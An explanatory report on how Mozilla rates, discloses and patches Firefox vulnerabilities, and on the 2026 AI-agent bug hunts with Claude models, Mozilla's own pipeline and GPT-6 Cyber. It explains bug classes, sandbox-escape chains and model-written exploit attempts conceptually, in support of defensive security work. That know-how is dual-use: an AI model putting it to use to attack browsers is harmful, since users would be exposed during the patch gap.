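# The 81 high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities found with GPT-6 Cyber and Mozilla's patches

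## How Firefox security bugs are rated, reported and fixed

On 5 November 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced that its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber, a model it built for security work, to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to do something the software should forbid. OpenAI said that Mozilla rated all 81 as high severity, the second-highest of its four ratings, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). According to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), the researchers gave Mozilla's engineers evidence, reproducible tests and proposed fixes, and Mozilla began shipping updates. Browsers attract attackers because they run strangers' code and process their images, fonts and video while also holding the user's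 logins. If a page can trigger a flaw, visiting that page may be enough to expose the user to an attack. Security bugs in Mozilla's products put millions of people at risk, according to Mozilla's *Security/Firefox/Security Bug Life Cycle*, a guide for its engineers.

### Separate processes and the sandbox

Firefox divides its work among processes with separate memory, so that the code most exposed to untrusted content has the least access to the computer. Mozilla's *Process Model* describes one parent process and many child processes. The parent process draws the browser's windows and menus, manages user profiles and starts the child processes. It runs without a sandbox, the set of restrictions that keeps code handling web pages from reaching the rest of the computer. Content processes are the child processes that load web pages and run their JavaScript, and they are sandboxed. To keep the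 two separate, Mozilla makes Firefox crash if a web page ever starts to load in the parent process.

According to Mozilla's *Security/Sandbox/Process model*, the sandbox prevents a content process from starting other programs, making dangerous calls to the operating system, or opening almost any files. The process can read Firefox's own essential program files and, with the parent's mediation, create temporary ones. When a page legitimately needs something more, its content process sends a request to the parent, which checks it and does the work on the page's behalf. These checks matter as much as the restrictions, because if the parent approved requests carelessly, an attacker in control of a content process could get a forbidden file by asking for it.

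Mozilla later separated websites from one another. In April 2021, according to Mozilla's *Introducing Firefox’s new Site Isolation Security Architecture* (2021), Firefox spread all ordinary web pages over eight content processes, so two unrelated sites could share memory. Mozilla judged that this fell short of its security standards and set out to give every site its own process. Mozilla now describes that arrangement as the normal one, with further separation for private windows, though content that Firefox cannot attribute to a particular site still runs in a shared process.

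Firefox sandboxes the helper process that decodes media but not the one that communicates with the graphics hardware. On macOS and some Linux configurations, it assembles the image of the page in a background thread of the parent process itself.

An attacker who wants to control the whole computer therefore usually needs at least two bugs. The first lets a malicious page run the attacker's machine code, but only within the content process for that page's site. The second lets the attacker get from there into the parent process. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, an account by three Mozilla engineers of an earlier AI-assisted search, adds that real attackers also have to defeat operating system protections, such as the random placement of code and data in memory.

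Researchers can study the second step, escaping the sandbox, without having achieved the first. Mozilla's rules for that search, and similar ones in its bug bounty programme, allow testers to alter Firefox's source code so that a content process behaves as if an attacker already controlled it, provided the altered code runs only inside the sandbox. A fully correct report of a sandbox escape can therefore cover only the second step of an attack.

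### The main classes of bug

Mozilla wrote much of Firefox in C++, a language in which programmers decide when the program frees memory it no longer needs. Mistakes in those decisions cause memory-safety bugs, which let a program read or write memory it should not.

In a use-after-free, a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, when something else may occupy the space. If an attacker can choose what goes there, the program may treat the attacker's data as its own. The error is like a theatre guest collecting a coat from peg 7 but keeping the ticket, then using it again after the attendant has hung someone else's coat there. "Incorrect boundary conditions", a phrase common in Mozilla's advisories, means that the program has failed to check properly where a block of memory ends, as if the attendant accepted a ticket for peg 21 in a cloakroom with 20 pegs and reached past the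 end of the row.

Such errors can survive for many years. The fixed bugs that Mozilla made public in its account include a 20-year-old use-after-free in the code for XSLT, an old language for transforming documents. Another of them was in table layout, where a table with enough rows overflowed a small internal counter. Fuzzers, tools that feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes, had missed that bug for years.

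The term "sandbox escape" describes what a bug allows, whatever the underlying mistake. For example, a use-after-free in the parent process can be a sandbox escape if a content process can trigger it. Mozilla's engineers now use the term only for bugs that target the parent process. According to Mozilla's *Security Bug Approval Process*, a bug that crosses into any other process counts as a privilege escalation.

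Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which prevents a script from one website from reading another site's pages or data. A same-origin bypass can result from a logic error in one of the checks behind that policy, without any memory bug. It could let a malicious page read the webmail that the user has open in another tab. The attacker would not gain control of the computer, but many people would consider the exposure of their email more serious.

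### What the four ratings mean

Mozilla rates each vulnerability critical, high, moderate or low. It has published two explanations of this scale, a working definition in its engineers' account of the AI-assisted search and an "impact key" above its list of security advisories.

| Rating | Engineers' definition | Impact key on the advisories page |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Technically the same as high, but the flaw is already public or attackers are known to be using it | Lets an attacker run code and install software while the user merely browses |
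| High | Normal behaviour, such as opening a web page, can trigger it | Lets an attacker take sensitive data from sites in other windows, or inject data or code into them, while the user merely browses |
| Moderate | Would be high, but the victim must take unusual and complex steps | Would be high or critical, but works only in uncommon configurations or after complicated or unlikely steps |
| Low | A nuisance far from harming the user, such as a safe crash | Minor flaws such as denial of service, small data leaks or spoofs |

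Mozilla's two explanations of its severity ratings match on low and moderate but differ on high and critical. In the impact key, a critical bug is a more serious kind of flaw than a high one, whereas in the engineers' definition the two are the same kind of flaw in different circumstances. Mozilla adopted the engineers' definition after its staff found that people were assigning and interpreting the critical rating in contradictory ways. That definition is the better guide to bugs rated in 2026 because it describes how the people rating them decide.

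Under that version, evidence of attacks in progress would make a bug critical rather than high. A bug can be rated high even if no one has written an exploit, the working code or input that uses a vulnerability in an attack. Mozilla generally does not build exploits to test how serious a bug is. Its engineers run the test case, an input that reliably triggers the bug, in a version of Firefox fitted with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects illegal uses of memory. If the tool reports a use-after-free or an out-of-bounds access, they rate the bug high and assume that a determined attacker could exploit it.

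Mozilla knowingly rates some bugs high that are probably impossible to exploit, because this lowers the chance of dismissing a dangerous one. It also saves work, since proving that a bug is exploitable can take far longer than fixing it. The 81 high ratings therefore show how many flaws Mozilla thought were urgent to fix, not how many ways there were to take over a computer. Most attacks need a chain of bugs, so attackers might be able to build far fewer than 81 complete attacks from these flaws.

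### From private report to patch

An outside researcher who finds a security bug in Firefox, such as a use-after-free in the code that plays video, usually follows coordinated disclosure, which means telling Mozilla privately and publishing the details only once a fix is available. Mozilla's *Firefox Security FAQ* directs such reports to a form in Bugzilla, the website where Mozilla tracks work on Firefox. Researchers can also email a report. Under Mozilla's policy, its security staff then enter the report in Bugzilla and mark it as security-sensitive if the danger warrants it.

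Bugzilla is open to the public, but outsiders can see only the number of a security-sensitive bug. According to Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs*, the title, comments, reporter and assigned engineer are all hidden. Most Mozilla developers can't see these details either until someone adds them to the bug.

Mozilla then triages the report, which means confirming it, removing duplicates, rating its severity and assigning someone to fix it. The triager first checks whether Mozilla can reproduce the problem. If the test case works, the entry changes from unconfirmed to new. If it doesn't, Mozilla questions the reporter and may eventually close the entry. Some bugs are plainly real, but nobody can trigger them at will. Mozilla calls these "the pit of despair". They often begin as automatic crash reports in which the crash came too long after the original mistake for anyone to trace the cause. A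 report with a dependable test case is valuable largely because it avoids this problem.

Checking for duplicates takes judgement because two test cases that look nothing alike may reach the same faulty line of code. Until someone has checked, the number of reports is only an upper limit on the number of bugs.

A bug rated high gets top priority by default, which means a fix in the current release. The assigned engineer should comment within three days, if only to say that other work comes first. Mozilla's life-cycle guide allows two weeks for fixing a critical bug and treats six weeks as a good maximum for a high one. The six-week maximum takes account of outside researchers' deadlines, since some publish 60 or 90 days after reporting, whether or not a fix exists. A fix that takes six weeks leaves 18 days for testing and release before a 60-day deadline.

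While writing the patch, the engineers look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. If fixing a wider pattern may take six months or more, Mozilla tells them to move any discussion of it out of the outside reporter's bug entry. It warns that AI tools are very good at using a description of a pattern to find new bugs.

### Landing a fix in public code

Another developer reviews the finished patch, as with any change to Firefox. The fix then appears in Firefox's public source code before users receive it. The life-cycle guide mentions documented and suspected cases of outsiders searching Firefox's changes for security patches. Anyone who recognises one can use it to find the flaw and attack users during the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible in public code and users having it installed.

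Mozilla used to disguise its security patches by describing them vaguely and holding back the tests. In most circumstances, a patch for a bug rated high also needed special approval before it could enter the code. The current approval rules are based on the assumption that disguise no longer works. From most fixes, AI tools can determine without human help what the flaw was and how to trigger it. In many cases, they can also produce a demonstration that an attacker could gain control. Mozilla now relies chiefly on shipping fixes quickly, and it has cut back the approval step to avoid slowing its developers down.

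Developers still need special approval to land patches for one dangerous category of flaws, those in the parent process that a content process can trigger. A developer requesting approval answers a few questions about how easily a reader could deduce the flaw from the patch, which older versions have the flaw, and how likely the patch is to break something else. The approvers usually let the developer land the patch whenever convenient, but they can also have it landed at once, held until nearer the release date, or bundled with unrelated work. A patch for the use-after-free in the video player would not need this approval if the flaw affected only a content process or a helper process.

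Mozilla still asks developers to leave words such as "security" and "exploitable" out of the public note that accompanies a change. Developers may now land test cases together with the patch, which they once never did. They should hold a test case back only if the flaw is unusually hard to work out from the patch or unusually hard to trigger, and then until at least four weeks after the fix has reached users. If Mozilla is right about the tools, these precautions probably won't delay an attacker with a capable model for long, but writing a vague note takes almost no effort.

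The patch goes first into the development version of Firefox. Patches for bugs rated critical or high are also automatically considered for the Extended Support Release (ESR), an older version that keeps receiving security fixes. A patch may not work correctly there if it depends on changes that the older version lacks. Mozilla therefore has testers who did not write the fix verify it, taking particular care with ESR.

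### Reading an advisory entry

When the release goes out, Mozilla publishes a security advisory listing the vulnerabilities it fixes. Each entry has a CVE, a public identifier for a vulnerability. Advisories include only flaws that were present in a released version, so they leave out any that engineers removed from the development code before a release contained them.

Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1* (2026), published on 17 November, has two entries, both rated high. The second, CVE-2026-130021, is titled "Use-after-free in the Audio/Video: Playback component", which gives the class of bug and the component, or part of Firefox, that contained it. The entry also lists the reporter, "Mozilla", the impact, "high", and a link to bug 2088644.

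"Mozilla" in the reporter line credits the finding to the company itself, not to an outside researcher or OpenAI, but does not identify how the bug was found. Mozilla's security team uses fuzzing, manual inspection and several AI models, and bugs found by any of these methods can be credited to "Mozilla".

The other entry, CVE-2026-130020, is titled "Privilege escalation due to incorrect boundary conditions in the Graphics: CanvasWebGL component on Android". Mozilla gives the effect first and then the cause. Web pages use WebGL to draw three-dimensional graphics, and the flaw affects only the Android version of Firefox. If the title follows the engineers' current labels, the bug let an attacker cross from one process into another that was not the parent, though Mozilla does not name the process in its advisory.

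Bugzilla numbers bugs in the order they are filed. The Android bug, number 2068592, was filed about 20,000 entries before the other, so bugs fixed in the same release are not necessarily reported together. CVE identifiers are less reliable for counting bugs. Until a change described in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026), Mozilla grouped memory-safety bugs that it had found itself, and one CVE could cover more than a hundred of them.

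Mozilla usually keeps the entry for a recently fixed security bug closed to the public until most users have had time to update, typically about six months and a couple of releases. Its security managers then open the entry, and outsiders can read the original report, the discussion and the reasons for the rating.

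## January to August 2026: the first large AI searches of Firefox's code

Mozilla had tried language models on Firefox's code for a few years before they were of much use. In its early trials, models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 read high-risk parts of the code and listed possible vulnerabilities. Mozilla saw some promise in the results, but too many of the reported flaws were false alarms for the method to be practical across the whole browser.

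A model that only reads code has to guess what the code will do when it runs. For example, a function may appear to use memory after releasing it, even though a check in another file makes that impossible. If the model reports this as a bug, an engineer has to find the check to disprove it. AI-written bug reports had a bad reputation among open-source developers until early 2026 because they took almost no effort to produce, but plausible false ones were slow to disprove.

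Agents took over most of that checking. An agent is a model that works in a loop, running a command, reading the output and choosing what to try next. It needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it code, tools, tasks and automatic checks of its results. If the harness can run Firefox, an agent that finds a possible use-after-free can write a test case, open it in the browser and see whether the error occurs. If it doesn't, the agent can revise the test case or drop the idea without an engineer having to read about it. Mozilla attributes the turnaround to both better harnesses and more capable models.

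### Two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6

Late in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers then built a harder test from old Firefox CVEs. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, reproduced a high percentage of them, but the researchers could not tell how much to trust this result because some of those bugs might have been in the model's training data. So they gave it the current version of Firefox and asked it to find bugs that nobody had reported.

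The team began with the JavaScript engine, which runs the scripts in web pages and which a researcher can study separately from the rest of the browser's code. After twenty minutes, Claude reported a use-after-free. One researcher confirmed it on a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox, two colleagues confirmed it again, and the team filed it in Bugzilla with a description and a patch that Claude had written. By then, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the engine.

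Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, told Anthropic to send more findings, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Slashdot's *How Anthropic's Claude Helped Mozilla Improve Firefox's Security* (2026). Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to submit its findings in bulk without validating each one, even when nobody was confident that a crash mattered for security. The Journal dates the two-week search to January, and Mozilla's engineers say they received the first set of bugs in February.

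By the end, Claude had scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files, and Anthropic had submitted 112 separate reports. Mozilla fixed most of the bugs in Firefox 148, which it released on 24 February, and issued 22 CVEs. In its advisory for that release, Mozilla (2026) credits all 22 to seven people "using Claude from Anthropic". Mozilla rated 14 of the vulnerabilities high severity, seven moderate and one low.

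| Part of Firefox | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript and WebAssembly | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Page structure (DOM) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Audio and video | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Stored data | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Image decoding | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Network cache | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The largest group is in the code where the search began. (WebAssembly is a compact format for programs that run inside web pages.) Thirteen of the 22 titles include the words "use-after-free". None includes "sandbox escape", and two other outside researchers reported the five sandbox escapes in the same advisory. Anthropic's team reported half of the advisory's 28 high-severity vulnerabilities, not counting the entries in which Mozilla groups its own finds.

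The 22 CVEs make up just under 20% of the 112 reports, and the 14 rated high make up one in eight. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* describes the remaining 90 as other bugs, most of which the company had already fixed. A number were assertion failures, which occur when a check in the code shows that one of the programmers' assumptions is untrue. Fuzzers commonly find those too, but Claude also found kinds of logic error that fuzzers had not uncovered before. In Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, Grinstead says that some of the bugs affected the user's experience but posed no direct security risk.

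Mozilla had asked for the crashes unsorted, so Anthropic did not claim that every report was a vulnerability. If it had, one in five would be a poor rate. In its advisory for Firefox 150, Mozilla (2026) credits the same seven people with three more CVEs, one rated high and two moderate, for bugs they had sent in a couple of months earlier. These bugs were probably among the 112 reports, which would bring the total to 25 CVEs, or 22%.

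Anthropic also had Opus 4.6 try to write exploits for the bugs it had found. It made several hundred attempts, at a cost of about $4,000, and succeeded with only two of the bugs. Both successes were in a test environment without Firefox's sandbox.

Ben Asher and colleagues put the 14 high-severity vulnerabilities at almost a fifth of the number Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. That implies a 2025 total of a little over 70, fewer than the 81 that OpenAI would announce in November. The comparison is rough, because a total based on CVEs would count dozens of grouped bugs as one.

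Mozilla's engineers began landing fixes within hours of the first reports, and Grinstead told Axios that the company had "mobilized as sort of an incident response" to triage more than 100 bugs. It called in several engineering teams to validate the findings and write patches. Mozilla's staff told Anthropic that the minimal test cases, detailed demonstrations of the problems, and candidate patches had made the reports easy to trust. They still patched the vulnerabilities independently.

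### How Mozilla's own pipeline works

After fixing the first of Anthropic's bugs, Mozilla built its own harness on top of its existing fuzzing system. The engineers started small, using Opus 4.6 to look only for sandbox escapes, which fuzzers are notoriously bad at finding. They watched the agent work in a terminal and adjusted its instructions. Even at this stage, they found what they call an impressive number of unknown vulnerabilities, some of which required reasoning about several processes at once. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026), published in mid-April, put the company's own additional finds after Anthropic's reports at "dozens".

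The harness became one part of a longer pipeline that runs from choosing what to search to shipping a fix. The engineers first direct the system to particular files and functions, based partly on their own judgement and partly on automated signals. For example, a file in the parent process that handles requests from web pages to store data would be an obvious target, because an attacker who controls a content process can send it anything.

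The system then starts many temporary virtual machines, each with its own copy of Firefox's source code, and gives the agent in each one a file to work on. Mozilla has added a lot of tooling around the instructions, but it still essentially tells the agent that there is a bug in this part of the code and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. Mozilla tells the agent this whether or not a bug exists, so a model that could only read code might invent one.

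Mozilla's rules allow agents looking for sandbox escapes to work on altered copies of Firefox. Grinstead explained the safeguards in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*. The machines the agents run on cannot publish their changes, and altered code never goes into Firefox. When an agent finishes, the system saves the agent's findings to an internal database and destroys the machine.

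Automatic confirmation makes the volume manageable. For memory-safety bugs, the harness checks whether AddressSanitizer reports an error when Firefox runs the test case, and sends the agent back to work if it does not. Grinstead said that fewer than 15 false positives had got through. In most of them, the agent had changed something an attacker could not, such as switching on a setting meant only for testing, so the bug was harmless in the browser people use. Mozilla updated the harness after each false positive to prevent similar mistakes.

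Fewer than 15 is a very low figure for a system that produced several hundred confirmed bugs, but it does not include the bugs that agents missed, which nobody can count. Grinstead also said the reliability depends on a clearly defined test of success. Memory-safety bugs have such a test, but there is no comparable signal when a page reads data that the same-origin policy should have kept from it, so for logic errors someone must first work out what a violation would look like.

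Mozilla then compares the confirmed findings with bugs it already knows about, since two agents working on neighbouring files can easily find the same faulty line. New bugs go through the same triage, patching, review and testing as any other security report. The agents sped up the search, but each bug still needed a careful fix. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort in the spring of 2026, and Mozilla's engineers describe months of long days.

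The developers who received the bugs also told the pipeline's builders what was wrong with the reports, and the builders repeatedly revised the system. Mozilla thinks other projects could reuse a harness like this one but would have to build most of the surrounding pipeline themselves, because it depends on each project's code, tools and procedures. The model is the easiest part to replace. In Mozilla's experience, a better model finds more candidate bugs, writes better test cases for them and explains their causes and effects more clearly.

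In May the engineers were planning to scan changes as developers added them to Firefox, as well as searching existing files. They expected scanning changes to work at least as well as searching files, and it could catch new bugs before they reached users.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the 423 fixes of April

The pipeline was already running when Anthropic gave Mozilla an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.6. On 21 April, Mozilla released Firefox 150 and announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that the release fixed 271 vulnerabilities the new model had identified. Mozilla wrote that a single bug of this kind would have been a "red-alert" in 2025.

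Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The high-severity share, 66%, was close to the 64% among Anthropic's 22 CVEs in February. Trivial bugs therefore don't explain the larger total, at least by Mozilla's deliberately cautious ratings.

Mozilla's advisory for Firefox 150 has 43 entries, not one for each of the 271 bugs Mozilla announced. Three of the entries are "roll-ups", CVEs that group bugs Mozilla found itself. They cover 154, 55 and 107 bugs, or 316 in total. That is 45 more than Mozilla announced, because its security team was also finding bugs by other means.

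Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its releases that month. Its engineers divided 111 of them into three roughly equal groups, so some of the figures below are approximate.

| How the bug was found | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview in Mozilla's pipeline, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in Mozilla's pipeline | about 37 |
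| Mozilla's other methods, such as fuzzing | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) attributes 271 of the month's fixes to AI. Adding the other bugs from the pipeline brings the number to about 345, or four in five of the month's fixes. Some of the outside bug reporters probably used AI as well.

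In 2025 Mozilla fixed between 20 and 30 security bugs a month, averaging 21.5 according to Security Boulevard. This rose to between 60 and 70 a month in February and March 2026, while Mozilla was working through Anthropic's reports and the first results from its own harness. April's total was six or seven times as high as in those months, and nearly 20 times the 2025 average. A chart that Anthropic published in March shows lower figures for 2025, fewer than 22 vulnerabilities in every month. Anthropic counted vulnerabilities by when people reported them, whereas Mozilla counted fixes.

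It is hard to tell how much of the April jump came from Mythos Preview. Between February and April, Mozilla changed the model, improved the harness, ran many more agents in parallel and assigned far more people to fixes. Its engineers have not described running both models on the same files with the same harness. They credit both the model and the harness, and roughly 37 of the April fixes were for bugs found with other models, which shows that the pipeline could find bugs without Mythos Preview.

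Mozilla made twelve of the bug reports public early to show other software developers what the tools could do. The twelve include the 20-year-old XSLT bug, the table overflow, and a 15-year-old bug in the element that captions groups of form fields, which an agent triggered by combining rare conditions in distant parts of the browser. Another agent simulated a malicious DNS server, which translates website names into network addresses, and made the parent process read past the end of a block of memory. Several of the twelve were sandbox escapes, and another bug bypassed the checks on data leaving a small inner sandbox that Firefox uses for third-party code libraries.

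Mozilla's engineers chose the twelve reports from work with several models, and they call the selection somewhat arbitrary. The reports are good evidence that agents can find intricate bugs in code that experts had tested heavily, but they do not establish how intricate the typical bug among the 271 was.

Mozilla went further in its April announcement, saying it had found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people could find and Mythos Preview could not, and no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. It argued from this that the bugs in Firefox are finite and that defenders can now win. The comparison rests on the judgement of staff who are well placed to make it, having spent years studying the work of outside researchers. But they were judging the bugs that the model had found, which would not include any kind of bug that it always misses. An outside researcher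 might still report a bug of that kind.

### What the agents could not get past

The search logs also show that the agents repeatedly tried and failed to escape the sandbox through prototype pollution, a technique that had worked for outside researchers in earlier years. JavaScript objects can inherit properties from a shared object called a prototype, so altering the prototype changes every object that inherits from it. Firefox's parent process runs some JavaScript of its own, and an attacker who could alter a prototype there might make trusted code misbehave and gain the parent's privileges.

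Mozilla had received several clever reports of such escapes. It addressed them together by freezing the prototypes in Firefox's parent process by default, so that code can no longer alter them. Mozilla saw many of the agents' attempts fail because of this change, which its engineers found more rewarding than fixing more bugs.

This is useful evidence because nobody had staged it. The agents were free to try any route into the parent process and repeatedly chose this one, but a defence that Mozilla had built against human researchers stopped them. It blocked a whole family of bugs, including any that Mozilla had never found. Brian Honan, a security consultant, told Help Net Security that the episode supported building security in at the design stage. The agents did reach the parent process by other routes, as the published sandbox escapes show.

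Mozilla has written newer parts of Firefox in Rust, a language that prevents many memory-safety bugs. But Mozilla believes that rewriting decades of C++ would mean stopping all other work, and that Rust would still not prevent every class of vulnerability, so much of the old code that the agents searched will remain in use.

### From May to August

Mozilla has published less about its summer AI searches. Its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026), which covers April to June, mentions only one AI search, the one with Mythos Preview, and gives no monthly totals. In the July to September newsletter, Braun and Kerschbaumer write that Mozilla was still using the most advanced models to find and fix bugs and that many recent releases had contained more security fixes.

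Counting the entries in Mozilla's advisories does not give the missing totals, because a single roll-up entry can cover many flaws. Firefox 150, released in April, had fewer entries than February's Firefox 148 (43 against 51) but fixed more flaws, with more than 300 in its roll-ups alone. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Mozilla Firefox* (2026) counts 42 vulnerabilities in Firefox 152, the June release, and the advisory for Firefox 154 in August has 58 entries. These counts are consistent with fixes staying near April's level over the summer or falling well below it.

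Four of the entries in Mozilla's August advisory for Firefox 154 are roll-ups. Mozilla had titled such entries "Memory safety bugs" in April, but now called them "Internally found bugs" and added that some showed signs of "another security-relevant defect" besides memory corruption (Mozilla, 2026). The advisory also lists four separate entries from Mozilla's fuzzing team, including two bypasses of the same-origin policy and an information leak from the form autofill feature. A traditional fuzzer watches for crashes, so it would be unlikely to detect flaws like these. Agents may have found some of them, since Mozilla built its AI harness on its fuzzing system, but the advisory does not identify the method.

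The same uncertainty applies to two flaws that Mozilla rated critical in July. Mozilla fixed them in Firefox 152.0.6 and said that exploit code for both was public, although it knew of no attacks (Mozilla, 2026). That fits its engineers' definition of a critical flaw. Christian Holler, a co-author of Mozilla's account of the AI pipeline, reported one of the two, which was in WebAssembly. He may have found it with an agent, a fuzzer or neither.

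Mozilla was meanwhile adapting to the larger volume of bugs. Starting with Firefox 151, released on 19 May, it planned to publish a small update every week between its four-weekly major releases, according to Brinkmann (2026). These updates had previously come at unpredictable times. With a weekly schedule, a finished fix would rarely have to wait long for a release.

Mozilla had also changed its bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for reports, because it was receiving more and more reports prepared with AI. Mozilla says the new rewards favour novel findings and the most serious classes of vulnerability. That makes sense, since its own agents can find ordinary memory-safety bugs in large numbers. According to the summary of *Firefox & security LLM* (2026), a talk at the Pass the SALT security conference, language models can speed up some security work, provided that people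 ground the output in evidence, review it and integrate it with care.

The first credits to OpenAI came in August, more than two months before it announced the findings of GPT-6 Cyber. Mozilla's advisory for Firefox 154 credits five vulnerabilities to Amy Burnett of OpenAI, four of them rated high. Three of those four are use-after-frees, in WebAssembly, the code for page structure, and the JavaScript engine's garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory. The other is a way around a protection in the garbage collector. The fifth vulnerability, rated low, is a timing error in the JavaScript engine. Unlike Anthropic's entries in February, which named Claude as the tool, Burnett's mention no model, so the advisory doesn't show whether OpenAI was already searching Firefox with AI that summer.

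## September and October 2026: Mozilla releases faster and lists each bug separately

Two weeks after the August release that first credited OpenAI, Mozilla began publishing major versions of Firefox twice as often, which affected how soon fixes for the bugs OpenAI found could reach users. By mid-October, Mozilla had also stopped using shared CVEs to group the memory-safety bugs it found itself, which changed the totals that people would later compare with OpenAI's 81.

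### A major version every two weeks

Until May 2026, Mozilla published a major version of Firefox every four weeks, with one smaller update, called a dot release, planned halfway through. Meehan (2026) told Firefox developers in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* that fixes could wait longer than necessary between these releases. The weekly schedule that began in May allowed for three dot releases between major versions, and Mozilla's release managers could skip any that weren't needed. They ended up needing more than three, with as many as six for Firefox 152.

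Mozilla announced in *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) that Firefox 155 would come out on 1 September, two weeks earlier than planned, and that a new major version would follow every two weeks. It wanted to get bug fixes and finished features to users sooner, and to replace an unpredictable series of dot releases with a regular schedule. It expected to publish dot releases less often but would still use them when needed. According to TechSpot, Mozilla director Sylvestre Ledru called the new schedule an "experiment" for the time being.

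Google was making the same change to Chrome. It had announced in March that Chrome would move from a release every four weeks to one every two weeks in September (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026, *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*). Google had already been releasing weekly security updates for Chrome since 2023, partly to shorten the patch gap.

A simple example shows what the new schedule does for a single fix. Suppose Mozilla publishes a major version on a Tuesday and an engineer finishes a patch on the Wednesday. Leaving out the time needed for testing, the patch would wait this long:

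| Schedule | Until the next major version | Until the next planned update of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change in May 2026 | 27 days | 13 days |
| May to August 2026 | 27 days | 6 days |
| From September 2026 | 13 days | 6 days, if there is a dot release that week |

This is close to the worst case. A patch finished the day before a major version would wait one day under any of these schedules. The average wait for a major version falls from about two weeks to one week.

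The weekly updates introduced in May had therefore already provided most of the speedup for the most urgent fixes. The September change speeds up fixes that Mozilla leaves for the next major version, which seem to be the great majority. The advisory for Firefox 160.0.1, a dot release, has two entries, whereas eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026) counts 77 flaws fixed in the major version of mid-October. Mozilla still published a dot release with security fixes exactly a week after each of Firefox 158, 159 and 160.

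Releasing faster removes only part of the delay between when a bug is reported and when users are protected. *How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026), a guide from Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, divides the process into triage, writing the patch, testing, any review by partner companies, delivery and activation. More frequent releases shorten the time a tested patch waits for delivery. They don't speed up testing or help someone who leaves the browser open for weeks without restarting it to activate the update.

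The new schedule also makes more work for the people who support Firefox. Mozilla says support questions rise by an average of 30% in the first ten days after a release. If that pattern continues, those ten busy days will come every 14 days instead of every 28. Mozilla acknowledged that its volunteers could burn out as the quiet periods became shorter.

### A separate CVE for each bug

Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), published on 13 October, begins with a note that Mozilla would no longer group all the memory-safety vulnerabilities it had found internally into a single CVE, and would list each bug individually. The August advisory for Firefox 154 still had four grouped CVEs, so Mozilla made the change in the eight weeks between those releases.

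Mozilla still publishes one advisory for each release, with a separate entry and CVE for each bug, although the note says that each bug now gets its own "advisory". For example, two entries in the Firefox 158 advisory describe sandbox escapes in the networking code. Mozilla found both and gave them consecutive bug numbers, but one is a use-after-free and the other involves incorrect boundary conditions. A roll-up would not have listed the component or type of mistake for each bug.

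Braun and Kerschbaumer write that Mozilla made the change because it anticipated a revision to the CVE Numbering Rules, which govern how software vendors and other organisations assign the identifiers. In early November they still described the revision as only "potential", so Mozilla had acted before it was required to.

The way Mozilla groups bugs can change its totals more than the number of bugs does. In a hypothetical example, Mozilla ships one release in August and another in October. Outside researchers reported two of the bugs fixed in each release, and Mozilla found the rest.

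| | Invented August release | Invented October release |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported by outsiders | 2 | 2 |
| Memory-safety bugs found by Mozilla | 10 | 4 |
| Bugs fixed in total | 12 | 6 |
| CVEs if Mozilla groups its own bugs | 3 | 3 |
| CVEs if Mozilla lists every bug | 12 | 6 |

If Mozilla switched methods between these releases, its published total would rise from three to six. A reader who saw only those totals would think Firefox's security problems had doubled, even though Mozilla had fixed half as many bugs.

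The effect on real releases can be much larger. If Mozilla had listed every bug separately in April, the advisory for Firefox 150 would have had about 356 entries instead of 43, more than four times as many as the one for Firefox 158. Mozilla had four weeks to accumulate fixes for Firefox 150, twice as long as for Firefox 158, but Firefox 150 still contained more than twice as many fixes per week, about 89 compared with 39.

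Autumn totals are also hard to compare because some press reports combine Firefox with Chrome. *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Dozens of Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) covers the updates at the start of September, when Mozilla released Firefox 155. MDN's *Firefox 156 release notes for developers* (2026) date the next version to 15 September. By the end of the month, when Firefox 157 was due, the combined total for the two browsers had passed 100, according to *Chrome, Firefox Updates Patch Over 100 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Firefox accounted for only part of that total, so it can't be compared directly with the 77 for Firefox 158. Firefox 159 then had 167 security patches, according to *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

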